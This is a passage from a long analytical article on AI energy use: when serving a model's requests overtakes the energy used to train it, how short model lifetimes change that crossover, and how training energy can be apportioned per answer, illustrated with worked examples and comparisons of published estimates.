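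The most common error is to assume full use until the listed retirement date. In the example, this gives 365 billion requests, which is 81% too high. The error can be larger for models that stay on an API long after leaving the app. If GPT-5 had 98 days of full use and then declined with the same 60-day half-life, its 491 days in service would be equivalent to about 184 days of full use. The error matters less for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because its 56 days in service can't amount to more than 56 days of full use.

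Attributing all of a service's traffic to one model is just as misleading. ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion requests a day go to several models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to three models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro), and a smaller one, GPT-5.4 mini, took over when paying users reached their limits. If the model in the example were part of a service that size, counting all 2.5 billion requests as its own would overstate its use by a factor of 2.5. Making both mistakes would give 912 billion requests, about 4.5 times the true total.

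An app's traffic can also understate a model's use, because it leaves out requests that developers send through the API. Ideally, an estimate would count each model's requests from both the app and the API. Without those figures, the estimator has to assume what share of the app's traffic went to the model, and should state that share because the total is directly proportional to it.

One model name can cover several versions. OpenAI kept three dated versions of GPT-4o on its API and shut down the oldest in October 2026, three months before the other two were scheduled to shut down. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without changing the name. Before adding up requests, an estimator has to decide whether to count such versions as one model, and the training energy must cover the same versions as the request count.

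### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has no final retirement date. Its developer can stop hosting it, but anyone with a copy can keep running it, and nobody has to report how often. Requests may go to the developer's app, dozens of hosting companies, private servers and laptops.

Older versions can remain popular after a successor appears. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares requests for the most-used open-weight models at hosting services. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together received 32% of these requests, while the newer V3.2 received about 25%. The data is a single snapshot of a selected group of models, so it can't show how quickly use of older versions declines.

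Models that people run themselves are harder still to count. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked Ollama servers that their owners had left open to the internet. Over a year it recorded 18.7 million sightings, counting each model once per internet address per day. From October 2025, a version of Ollama from 2024 was often among the three most common versions, so many of these servers had probably gone more than a year without an update.

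A sighting shows that a model was installed, but not whether anyone used it. The most common model by the end was SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its rank is weak evidence of its share of requests or energy. The count also misses every server behind a firewall, which presumably includes most serious business use.

For an open-weight model, the requests that hosting services report give only a lower bound on total use. OpenRouter handled 14.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's models in the year to November 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, but that excludes DeepSeek's own app and everyone who ran the models elsewhere. Estimating the worldwide total from this figure would require knowing OpenRouter's share of all DeepSeek use, which nobody has measured.

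## Calculating when use overtakes training, and what a shorter life changes

Two formulas give a model's crossover point, one as a number of requests and the other as a number of days:

requests needed = training energy ÷ mean energy per request

days needed = training energy ÷ inference energy per day

The number of requests depends on the model and on how efficiently its provider runs it. The number of days also depends on how many people use it.

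*Power Hungry Processing* (2023) may contain the first published calculation of this kind, for BLOOMz, a family of small open models. Training and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version took 59 MWh, and each request took 0.1 Wh, so use would match that energy after about 593 million requests. The 560-million-parameter version would need only 205 million, because it took less than a fifth as much energy to train and fine-tune but more than half as much per request.

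### A 310 GWh run at a billion requests a day

Suppose a training run uses 310 GWh, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the finished model answers a billion requests a day. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary chat requests use about 0.7 GWh, or 1.7 GWh if a tenth of them are long. This example is hypothetical because xAI's traffic is not public and the request estimates come from other companies' models.

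310 GWh ÷ 0.7 GWh a day = 443 days

310 GWh ÷ 1.7 GWh a day = 182 days

At a billion requests a day, the energy used to answer requests matches the energy used in training after 443 billion requests (443 days) at the lower daily energy rate, or 182 billion (182 days) at the higher one. The lower rate is 0.73 GWh a day before rounding, which would give 425 days, so the last two digits of 443 mean little.

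If the developer replaces the model sooner, the energy used for inference may never reach the energy used for training. The next table gives inference energy divided by training energy, so a value above 1 means inference used more.

| Equivalent days of full use | At 0.7 GWh a day | At 1.7 GWh a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 180 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 365 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 730 | 1.65 | 4.0 |

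The rows are in equivalent days of full use, not days in service. The model in the earlier example loses its users gradually and is retired after a year, which gives it 201 equivalent days. Its ratios are therefore 0.45 and 1.1, not the 0.82 and 2.0 in the 365-day row. If a developer withdrew the model after 56 days, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the ratios would be at most 0.13 and 0.31.

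The training energy is uncertain too. If it is between 200 and 600 GWh, a reasonable range for Grok 4, use overtakes training after 286 to 857 days at the lower rate and 118 to 353 days at the higher one. A year of full use is therefore enough for some of these combinations but not others. Ninety days is not enough for any of them, since the highest ratio of inference energy to training energy is 0.77.

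### With all development energy

In 2024, final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing. If the same were true of the hypothetical developer, its development energy would be 3,100 GWh, and each ratio would be a tenth as large.

| Equivalent days of full use | At 0.7 GWh a day | At 1.7 GWh a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 180 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 365 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 730 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

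Inference energy would overtake training energy after 12 years at the lower rate and 5 years at the higher one. GPT-4's June 2023 version was available on OpenAI's API for 40 months, which is very long by current standards.

A developer with several models should compare the 3,100 GWh with the energy used by requests to all of them. If the 3,100 GWh were one year's development energy, inference would have to average 8.5 GWh a day to match it. That is 12 billion requests a day at 0.7 Wh each, or 5 billion at 1.7 Wh, compared with the 2.5 billion a day reported for ChatGPT. A developer with many coding-agent users could match it with far fewer requests, because at 150 Wh per instruction, 8.5 GWh is 57 million instructions a day.

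The tenfold multiplier may be too high for companies that follow the leaders. Epoch AI suggests that such companies should need fewer experiments because they can learn from existing models. MiniMax's share of computing used for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, so data from three companies are not enough to settle the question.

### If use grows

So far, use has been constant. If it doubles at regular intervals, the total is:

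cumulative energy = starting daily energy × (doubling time ÷ 0.693) × (2^(days ÷ doubling time) − 1)

If use doubles every six months (182.5 days), the total reaches 310 GWh after about 260 days instead of 443. At the higher starting rate, it takes 139 days instead of 182. Growth makes less difference there because the crossover comes before use has doubled.

Use of a single model rarely grows for that long. By day 260, the model would be answering 2.7 billion requests a day, but OpenAI released a successor to GPT-5 after 98 days. Over 98 days, the same growth raises inference energy from 69 GWh to 83 GWh, still barely a quarter of the training energy.

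Figures for the growth of AI use nearly always cover all models together. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重” 数字能源新型负荷爆发式增长* (2026) reports that China's daily token use rose about a thousandfold in two years, which works out to doubling about every 73 days.

Putting that doubling time into the formula would be a mistake. According to the same CCTV report, the electricity use of China's internet data services grew by just over 40% in a year. That sector does much more than run AI models, so the two growth rates are not directly comparable, but energy use has clearly grown more slowly than token use. The energy used per token has fallen, and many of the extra tokens are probably cached input, which takes little energy to process.

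### If energy per request falls

Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy of Google's median Gemini request fell 33-fold in a year. If the number of requests stays constant and their energy keeps falling at that rate, the total approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = starting daily energy × 365 ÷ natural logarithm of the yearly factor

= 0.7 GWh × 365 ÷ 3.50

= 73 GWh

Inference energy would never reach 310 GWh, however long the model stayed in service. Even starting from 1.7 GWh a day, the total would never exceed 177 GWh. A much slower fall can also keep inference from overtaking training if it continues every year. At the lower starting rate, a fall by a factor of more than 2.3 each year is enough, and at the higher rate, a factor of more than 7.4.

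But Google could change which model answered the median request, so most of that fall would not apply to a fixed model. Fuller use of the machines, the part that would most clearly apply, contributed a factor of only 1.4.

Oviedo and colleagues allow for larger energy savings in their forecasts. In their cautious example, better serving software cuts energy per request by a factor of 2, and better chips and data centres cut it by a further factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 3. Even this may slightly overstate the savings for one model, because they count sending easy requests to a smaller model as a serving improvement.

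The next table compares the variants. In those with factors of 1.4 and 3, energy per request falls steadily during the first year and then stays level.

| Variant | Days to crossover from 0.7 GWh a day | Days to crossover from 1.7 GWh a day |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use and energy per request | 443 | 182 |
| Use doubles every six months | 260 | 139 |
| Energy per request falls by a factor of 1.4 | 551 | 200 |
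| Energy per request falls by a factor of 3 | 1,029 | 264 |
| Energy per request falls 33-fold every year | Never | Never |

Growth in use and gains in efficiency may also offset each other. If use doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year, which would more than cancel a threefold fall in energy per request. Oviedo and colleagues also warn of a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes answers cheaper and people then ask for more and longer ones.

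### Does use overtake training "within months"?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* says that the energy for serving a widely used model "can exceed the one-time cost of training within months", but gives no training energy, request count or energy per request. For the claim to hold for the 310 GWh run, the model would need the following traffic.

| Crossover within | Inference energy per day | Requests per day at 0.7 Wh | Requests per day at 1.7 Wh |
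|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.4 GWh | 4.9 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 180 days | 1.7 GWh | 2.5 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 365 days | 0.85 GWh | 1.2 billion | 0.5 billion |

If a single model handled all of ChatGPT's reported traffic at 0.7 Wh per query, the energy spent on use would overtake training energy in about six months. Several models share that traffic, so for a training run this large the claim holds only for an exceptionally popular model or one that does a lot of long reasoning or agent work. At 150 Wh per instruction, use would overtake training in six months with 11 million agent instructions a day.

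Smaller training runs need less use before inference energy exceeds training energy. GPT-4's final run used an estimated 33 to 42 GWh, which a billion requests a day at 0.7 Wh each would match in 47 to 60 days. At the same energy per request, about 160 million requests a day would match a 40 GWh run within a year.

The claim would also be easy to satisfy if Stanford HAI's own chart of energy per request were right. The chart puts Grok 4 at 11.9 Wh for a medium-length request, so 26 billion requests would match 310 GWh, which would take 261 days at 100 million requests a day. However, the 11.9 Wh comes from Jegham and colleagues, whose method gave 5.6 times as much energy as Oviedo and colleagues' for similar DeepSeek models. If the same correction applied to Grok 4, matching 310 GWh would take about 146 billion requests, or four years at the same rate.

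The claim that use can overtake training "within months" is therefore correct, because it holds for some realistic inputs. It is a poor rule for the largest training runs, and it cannot be used to predict whether a particular model will stay in heavy use long enough for that to happen.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey of the field, goes further and claims that a model answering a billion requests a day matches its training energy "within a few weeks". The only recent training run mentioned in the passage is of GPT-4's class. The claim is about right for such a run, which would reach crossover in 19 to 25 days at the higher rate and seven to nine weeks at the lower. For a 310 GWh run to reach crossover in four weeks, the average request would have to use 11 Wh.

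A crossover estimate can also come out short if it uses the request count for a smaller model. *Power Hungry Processing* similarly claims that the energy for using ChatGPT would overtake its training energy after a few weeks or months if 10 million users a day made one request each. At that rate, it takes 59 days to reach 593 million requests, which is the crossover for BLOOMz-7B. But ChatGPT's models were probably much larger, and larger BLOOMz models needed more requests to reach crossover.

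### Repeated replacement makes training a continuing demand

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* describes the main energy burden as having moved from one-time training to recurring inference. Training happens once for each model, but a developer that keeps replacing its models also keeps training new ones. Its training energy can then be averaged over time, like the energy of any other regular activity:

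average training power = training energy per model ÷ hours between models

The next table applies this calculation to training runs of 310 GWh each. It holds inference constant at 0.7 or 1.7 GWh a day, an average of 29 or 71 MW.

| A new model every | Training energy over 24 months | Average training power | Inference ÷ training at 0.7 GWh a day | Inference ÷ training at 1.7 GWh a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
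| 24 months | 310 GWh | 18 MW | 1.65 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 620 GWh | 35 MW | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1,240 GWh | 71 MW | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 2,480 GWh | 142 MW | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Training a large new model every three months can use 1.24 TWh a year. That is about as much electricity as a chat service would use to answer 10 billion ordinary requests a day, which Oviedo and colleagues estimate at about 1.2 TWh a year with modest efficiency gains. ChatGPT was reported to handle a quarter as many requests.

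Runs this frequent would also have to overlap at least slightly if each lasted 100 days. A 310 GWh run of that length draws 129 MW on average.

The table assumes that each new model takes 310 GWh to train. A successor made by continued training may need much less, and a completely new model may also need less than its predecessor. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though it expected training compute to start growing again.

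### Users move to the successor

One objection is that when a developer retires a model, its users move to its successor, so total inference energy does not fall.

The two-year comparison assumes that people make the same number of requests however often the model is replaced. At the lower rate, inference uses 511 GWh over 24 months whether one model answers all the requests or eight models answer them in succession. Training energy rises from 310 GWh for one model to 2,480 GWh for eight. Shorter lives therefore lower the ratio of inference to training energy because the developer trains more often.

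How quickly users switch to a new model hardly matters for the developer's total, because any request the new model does not answer goes to an older one and still counts. The speed of switching matters only for calculations about a single model.

Fast growth in demand could keep the ratio of inference energy to training energy from falling. A developer that goes from one new model a year to four needs four times as much daily inference energy to keep the same ratio. Demand for tokens may well grow that much, but newer models may also use less energy per token. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing power would push everyday users toward smaller, cheaper models, and that these models will soon match today's best.

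The 33-fold fall in energy per request applies here because the service changes its models, though it would be wrong to apply it to a fixed model. Suppose the service handles a steady billion requests a day, which together use 0.7 GWh a day at first, and energy per request then falls at that rate. Inference uses 71 GWh in the first year, less than a quarter of the energy of one training run. Google's total inference energy may not have fallen, because the number of requests may have grown. But faster replacement can lower a developer's inference energy while raising its training energy.

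### Spending more on training to make answers cheaper

When developers design a model, they can also choose, within limits, how to divide energy between training and inference. A smaller model uses less energy per token, and developers can train it on more text to make it as good as a larger one.

The usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula DeepMind researchers published in 2022 that predicts a model's quality from its number of parameters and training tokens. By this formula, a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards.

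In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added inference to the formula and concluded that developers expecting about a billion requests or more should train smaller models for longer. They trained 47 models to test this and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted only to models with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help.

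*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* estimates the crossover point for Meta's Llama models, which is the number of requests each model must answer before inference has emitted as much carbon as training.

| Model | Training emissions | Requests needed on a fully loaded server | Requests needed at one request per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62 tons | 13.3 billion | 1.13 billion |
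| Llama 3.1 8B | 420 tons | 276 billion | 9.12 billion |

Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Training the smaller, newer model therefore emitted nearly seven times as much carbon as training the older one, while each request to it used a third as much energy on a full server. As a result, the newer model must serve 21 times as many requests before use overtakes training. The request counts are probably too high for both models, because the inference measurements cover only part of the server's energy use.

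A lightly loaded server uses more energy per request, so it reaches the crossover after fewer requests, but not in less time. A single copy of Llama 3.1 8B answering one request per second would take 289 years to reach 9.12 billion requests.

A late crossover is not a sign of waste, since the developer may have spent more on training precisely to save energy later. Whether that pays depends on the extra training energy and the saving. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Per request, it becomes:

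requests needed to repay extra training = extra training energy ÷ energy saved per request

Suppose the developer of the 310 GWh model can use another 31 GWh to cut the average request from 0.7 to 0.5 Wh. The model must then serve 155 billion requests to save as much energy as the developer added, which takes 155 days at a billion requests a day.

| Equivalent days of full use | Energy saved on requests | Net result |
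|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 GWh | 13 GWh lost |
| 180 | 36 GWh | 5 GWh saved |
| 365 | 73 GWh | 42 GWh saved |

Extra training that clearly saves energy over a year can therefore use more energy than it saves if the developer replaces the model after three months. It may still make financial sense, for example because a smaller model needs fewer chips at busy times.

The formula works only if the lower-energy model is good enough to replace the other. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* measured 0.68 joules per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.44 for a 13-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model would make up for each extra MWh of training after 4.7 billion tokens. But the distilled 7-billion model scored 0.78 on the study's quality measure, against 0.99 for the ordinary 13-billion model. Its users might need several attempts or go back to the larger model.

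Several attempts can still take less compute overall if it is easy to check which answer is right. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model size and training length when a small model can make many attempts with the compute a large model uses for one. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best model was much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Such models kept their advantage after fine-tuning.

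All of those models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. The result also doesn't depend on service life, because Roberts and colleagues set separate limits for training compute and for inference compute per token. Their recommendation is the same whether a model serves a thousand requests or a trillion.

Developers can make the opposite trade by training less and letting the model reason for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that on some mathematics and science tests, a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a similar model that reasons. If training energy rose in proportion to compute, a 31 GWh run plus reasoning could replace a 310 GWh run and save 279 GWh of training energy.

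Heavy use would soon cancel the 279 GWh saving. Oviedo and colleagues' median energy per request is 3.6 Wh higher for long answers than for ordinary ones. If every request needed that much more, 78 billion requests would use up the saving. At a billion requests a day, that would take 78 days. Reasoning looks better for a model that has a very short life or few users, or that reasons only on hard requests.

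### Why the two might be of similar size

If developers can trade training against inference, they have a reason to keep either one from becoming far larger than the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes this argument, starting from a rough observation about OpenAI. The company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day at the time, or 36 trillion a year. Models then were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use. A year of inference therefore needed about as much compute as one training run.

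As a rule of thumb, a developer who uses ten times more training compute can cut inference compute to a tenth without making the answers worse. Under this rule, total compute is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts. For example, a developer who uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same quality with 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20.

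For other exchange rates, suppose that raising training compute by β powers of ten allows a cut in inference compute of α powers of ten. The cheapest split is then:

inference compute ÷ training compute = β ÷ α

In Epoch AI's example, a tenfold increase in training allows a hundredfold cut in inference, so β is 1 and α is 2. The best split of 300 units of compute is 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer that starts with 150 units of each can reduce its total to about 283, with no loss of quality, by using more compute for training and less for inference. If it starts with 200 and 100, the same proportional changes raise the total to about 315.

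Training or inference should use ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate between them is extreme. In Epoch AI's table of known techniques, overtraining uses up to 1.2 powers of ten more training compute to save 0.7 powers of ten in inference compute. If that were the only technique, inference should use 1.7 times as much compute as training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which 10,000 times more reinforcement learning achieves only as much as 100 times more inference. Even if that rate applied to all training, inference should use only twice as much compute as training. Epoch AI considers the data behind Ord's figure thin.

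The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The developer can still trade one for the other. If it has already used every known way to make answers cheaper, inference can grow without limit.
- It knows in advance how much people will use the model.
- It wants the cheapest way to provide a given quality of answer.
- A unit of compute costs the same in training and in use. Chips often calculate less efficiently when writing answers, so equal compute may mean more energy for inference.

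The argument still holds for a short-lived model if the developer expects the short life, because it can then train less. The model that took 310 GWh to train uses 63 GWh for inference over 90 days of full use at the lower rate, for a total of 373 GWh. If the exchange rate is one-for-one and energy is proportional to compute, the same answers would have needed only 140 GWh for training and 140 GWh for inference. A developer that still chooses the larger run may have expected the model to last longer, or it may care more about having the most capable model for three months than about saving a quarter of the energy.

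## Dividing training energy among answers and successor models

Some published figures for the energy of one AI answer include a share of the energy used to train the model. This share, called the amortised training energy, is the training energy divided by the number of requests the model serves in its life. Training energy can also be divided between an old model and a new one built from it, because both depend on the same training run.

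### The life-cycle formula

Engineers use life cycle assessment to add up the resources that a product takes to make, use and dispose of. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI models need the same treatment. An assessment starts by fixing a functional unit, which is the amount of service to measure. In their example it is a batch of requests, and its cost is:

cost per unit = inference cost + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) ÷ lifetime inferences

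The hardware share is the time the work occupies a chip, as a fraction of the chip's usable life. For operating electricity alone that term drops out. Per request, this leaves:

energy including training = mean inference energy + (experiment energy + training energy) ÷ lifetime requests

Fernandez and colleagues apply their formula to OLMo 2 7B, using data from *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They calculate in carbon, but the same data can be expressed in watt-hours. The final training run used 157 MWh, and a chip processing full batches used about 0.0075 Wh per request.

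| Lifetime requests | Training energy per request | Total per request | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.157 Wh | 0.165 Wh | 95% |
| 10 billion | 0.016 Wh | 0.023 Wh | 68% |
| 100 billion | 0.0016 Wh | 0.0091 Wh | 17% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0002 Wh | 0.0077 Wh | 2% |

Increasing lifetime use from 1 billion to 10 billion requests divides the total energy per request by seven, while increasing it from 100 billion to a trillion lowers the total by only 16%. Fernandez and colleagues also find the result "extremely sensitive" to lifetime use until the model has served at least tens of billions of requests. The threshold depends on how busy the server is. At one request per second, each answer used about 0.15 Wh, so training makes up only a tenth of the total after 10 billion requests.

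The table leaves out the energy used in experiments, although the formula includes it. The Allen Institute's 375 experimental runs at the 7-billion-parameter size used 196 MWh, more than the final run of OLMo 2 7B. The institute trained several models of that size, so only part of the 196 MWh belongs to OLMo 2 7B. Assigning all of it to that model would raise its training energy from 157 MWh to 353 MWh.

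One objection is that this kind of accounting is unnecessary for the largest models. If inference uses most of the energy, as Meta and Google have reported for their own AI power use, counting inference energy should be enough. Fernandez and colleagues accept that this may be enough in some cases, but reply that training energy is still substantial, since a model must serve billions of requests before inference exceeds it. They also say that newer uses, such as teams of agents, may add further stages to count.

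Their reply is stronger for large models than their small example suggests. A company's overall split between training and inference energy is a poor guide to the split for any one of its models. A model that took 310 GWh to train must serve hundreds of billions of requests, rather than billions, before inference has used as much energy as training. If it serves 201 billion requests, training is 69% of the total at 0.7 Wh per request and still 48% at 1.7 Wh.

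### What 310 GWh adds to each answer

The 201 billion requests come from the earlier example of a model that loses its users gradually and retires after a year. Dividing a 310 GWh run among them gives:

310 GWh ÷ 201 billion requests = 1.5 Wh per request

310 GWh ÷ 1 trillion requests = 0.31 Wh per request

Adding 0.7 Wh of inference energy for the answer brings the totals to 2.2 Wh and 1.0 Wh. The training energy is also uncertain. If the run used between 200 and 600 GWh, the share per request over 201 billion requests is between 1.0 and 3.0 Wh. The crossover point is 443 billion requests, where each request's share of 310 GWh equals its inference energy of 0.7 Wh.

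Nobody knows how many requests a model will serve until it retires. By day 120 the example model has served 120 billion, so each request's share of the training energy is 2.6 Wh so far. To publish a lifetime figure that day, the developer has to forecast the remaining requests. If it expects a trillion requests in total and gets 201 billion, it understates the training energy per answer by a factor of five. Short lives make this mistake more likely, because a competitor's release can end a model's heavy use months earlier than its developer planned.

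Dividing training energy equally among requests is also questionable when the requests differ greatly. Suppose a tenth of the 201 billion requests are long, so the average inference energy is 1.7 Wh per request. The developer could divide the 310 GWh of training energy equally or in proportion to the inference energy each request uses.

| Kind of request | Inference energy | Training share, equal for all | Training share, by inference energy |
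|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| Long | 10.4 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 9.5 Wh |

For a model that serves both chat and agents, dividing training energy in proportion to inference energy is usually more sensible than dividing it equally among requests. An equal division gives a one-line question the same share of training energy as an hour of programming by an agent. Dividing by inference energy also matches how developers plan, since agents now take up much of the computing they build for. But it requires knowing the total inference energy, which is even harder to find than the number of requests.

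### Published figures that include training

Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide gives one such figure, 0.6 Wh for a short message to a free chatbot. The guide doesn't show how Epoch AI calculated it, and doesn't give the energy of the answer alone or the number of requests that share the development energy.

A calculation in the blogger Andy Masley's *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* suggests one possible method. Masley starts from 0.3 Wh for a typical answer and assumes that about 40% of the energy used for AI in the United States goes to training new models. The 0.3 Wh is then the other 60%, so the total with training included is 0.5 Wh per answer.

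Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each took a third of AI's power in 2025. If training and inference are equal, the same method doubles Epoch AI's earlier figure of 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT request to 0.6 Wh. Including experiments would make it 0.9 Wh. The 0.6 Wh figure may come from this calculation, but that is a guess, and an estimate that used a different energy for the answer could reach the same number.

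Estimating training energy from an industry-wide share is quick and doesn't require knowing how many requests a model serves in its lifetime. But it hides the effect of a short life, because a model withdrawn after eight weeks gets the same percentage added as one that lasts three years. The figure describes an average AI service at one moment, so it is of little use for comparing two models.

A rough check suggests that 0.3 Wh of development energy per message is low if every ChatGPT message gets an equal share. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it adds up to 274 GWh a year, less than one training run the size of Grok 4's would use. OpenAI's 2024 R&D spending would have paid for roughly 2.1 to 4.3 TWh, or 2.3 to 4.7 Wh per message over a year of that traffic. These figures come from different years, and the conversion from dollars is crude. A short message from a free user should probably get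 much less than the average, because OpenAI also has paying users and outside developers whose requests use far more energy.

### Mistral's life-cycle study

The French company Mistral could have settled the matter for at least one model, Mistral Large 2. It carried out a life-cycle assessment of the model with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the work. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises the assessment.

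The study gives one total for training and 18 months of use: 20,400 tons of CO₂ equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and a measure of the minerals consumed. It also gives 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent for a 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat. It reports no figures in watt-hours and doesn't separate training from use. The period is also puzzling, because the 18 months end in January 2025 but Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024.

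The company's chart also doesn't separate training from inference. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that it attributes 85.5% of the greenhouse gas emissions to "Model training & inference", with the rest coming from sources such as server manufacturing. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, also wished that Mistral had split the two. The news site The Decoder wrote that training was responsible for more than 85% of the emissions, but that figure includes inference.

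The two published numbers give a rough upper limit on how many answers Mistral Large 2 had served. At 1.14 grams each, about 18 billion answers would account for the entire 20,400 tons. Training therefore accounts for more than half of the total if the model had served fewer than about 9 billion answers of that length. Mistral AI has not published the actual number.

The study recommends calculating the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle, so that developers can check that their training is "amortized, and not wasted". However, Mistral proposes that companies use this ratio internally and disclose it only if they wish. It would require them to disclose only the absolute impact of training and the marginal impact of an answer. Without a request count, outsiders couldn't use those two figures to work out each answer's share of the training energy.

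### Should a request include any training energy?

People disagree about whether to add any training energy to a user's request. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the main argument against doing so, which is that training uses energy upfront and models "don't wear out after they are trained". Driving a car wears it out and hastens its replacement, so it makes sense to spread the energy of building the car over the miles driven. Sending a message to a chatbot doesn't hasten the model's replacement, because developers retire models when better ones are available, regardless of how much people have used them.

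On this view, the right figure is marginal electricity use, meaning the extra electricity that one more request requires. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) charts this measure, excluding training, and gives about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT request.

The opposing argument is that using the current model affects future training, even though the energy for training the current model is already spent. Developers train the next model because they expect people to use it, and they base that expectation partly on how much people use the current one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives some evidence that customers affect what developers train. It argues that OpenAI designed GPT-5 under strong market pressure, partly because Anthropic's models had been better at coding and OpenAI stood to lose revenue.

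Demand can lead to more training without adding to the energy use that each request causes, though, depending on what the extra training is for. Under Epoch AI's one-for-one rule for trading training against inference, the lowest-energy plan for the earlier example of 90 billion requests used 140 GWh for training and 140 GWh for inference, or 1.6 Wh of inference per request.

If the developer expects 10% more requests, training and inference energy both rise by about 5%, to 147 GWh each, because the best amount of training under this rule grows with the square root of the number of requests. The 9 billion extra requests add 14 GWh, or about 1.5 Wh each, which is no more than the inference energy alone. Half of the 14 GWh is extra training, but that training saves about as much energy on the other answers as it uses. So if developers respond to demand only by reducing the energy per answer,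 the marginal figure without training is correct.

The result changes if demand leads them to train more capable models, or to train new ones more often. That energy doesn't pay for itself in cheaper answers. The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic looks more like this, and so do the release schedules of 2026. A simple way to express it is:

training energy caused by one request = responsiveness × training energy per model ÷ requests per model

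Responsiveness is the percentage by which training energy rises when expected use rises by 1%. A request causes no training if responsiveness is zero and the full average share if it is one, which is 1.5 Wh for the 310 GWh model with 201 billion requests. The true value is probably in between, and no source measures it. A short message from a free user presumably has less influence on OpenAI's plans than a large company's decision to switch to Claude.

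The marginal figure is the better guide for a person deciding whether to send one more message, but it's the wrong figure for a whole service. If every user of the model that took 310 GWh to train counted only the inference energy of their own requests, the total would leave out all of the training energy. And if all the requests disappeared, the developer would have no reason to train a successor. A company reporting its energy per answer, or a government estimating the energy use of AI, should therefore use the average and include training.

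Whichever figure an estimate uses, it should count each training run once. Suppose an estimate assigns a model's users the energy used to train that model, because they benefit from it, and also the energy used to train the next model, because they encourage it. The next model's training would then be counted twice, because it would also be assigned to that model's own users.

Masley partly agrees with both sides, since he includes training in the 0.5 Wh but objects to adding anything broader. Some critics argue that users of AI are complicit in the whole expansion of data centres. Masley replies that a comparison must draw the same boundary around both things. An AI answer may use as much energy as nine seconds of television, but if we add the infrastructure behind AI, we must also add the infrastructure behind television. Similarly, people quote a car's emissions per mile without including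 the energy used to maintain roads.

This is a good rule for comparisons, but it doesn't show that the broader energy is small. It also doesn't settle cases where new demand is making one kind of infrastructure grow much faster than the other.

### The energy of raising a human

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known comparison of this kind on 20 February 2026. He was answering a question in New Delhi about the energy needed to train large models, according to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as replying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He mentioned 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time.

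Altman complained that people compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses to answer a single question. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports the complaint at more length. Altman is right that the comparison is unfair, because it counts years of preparation for billions of answers on the model's side and no preparation on the human's. The usual remedy is to divide training energy by the number of requests the model serves over its lifetime.

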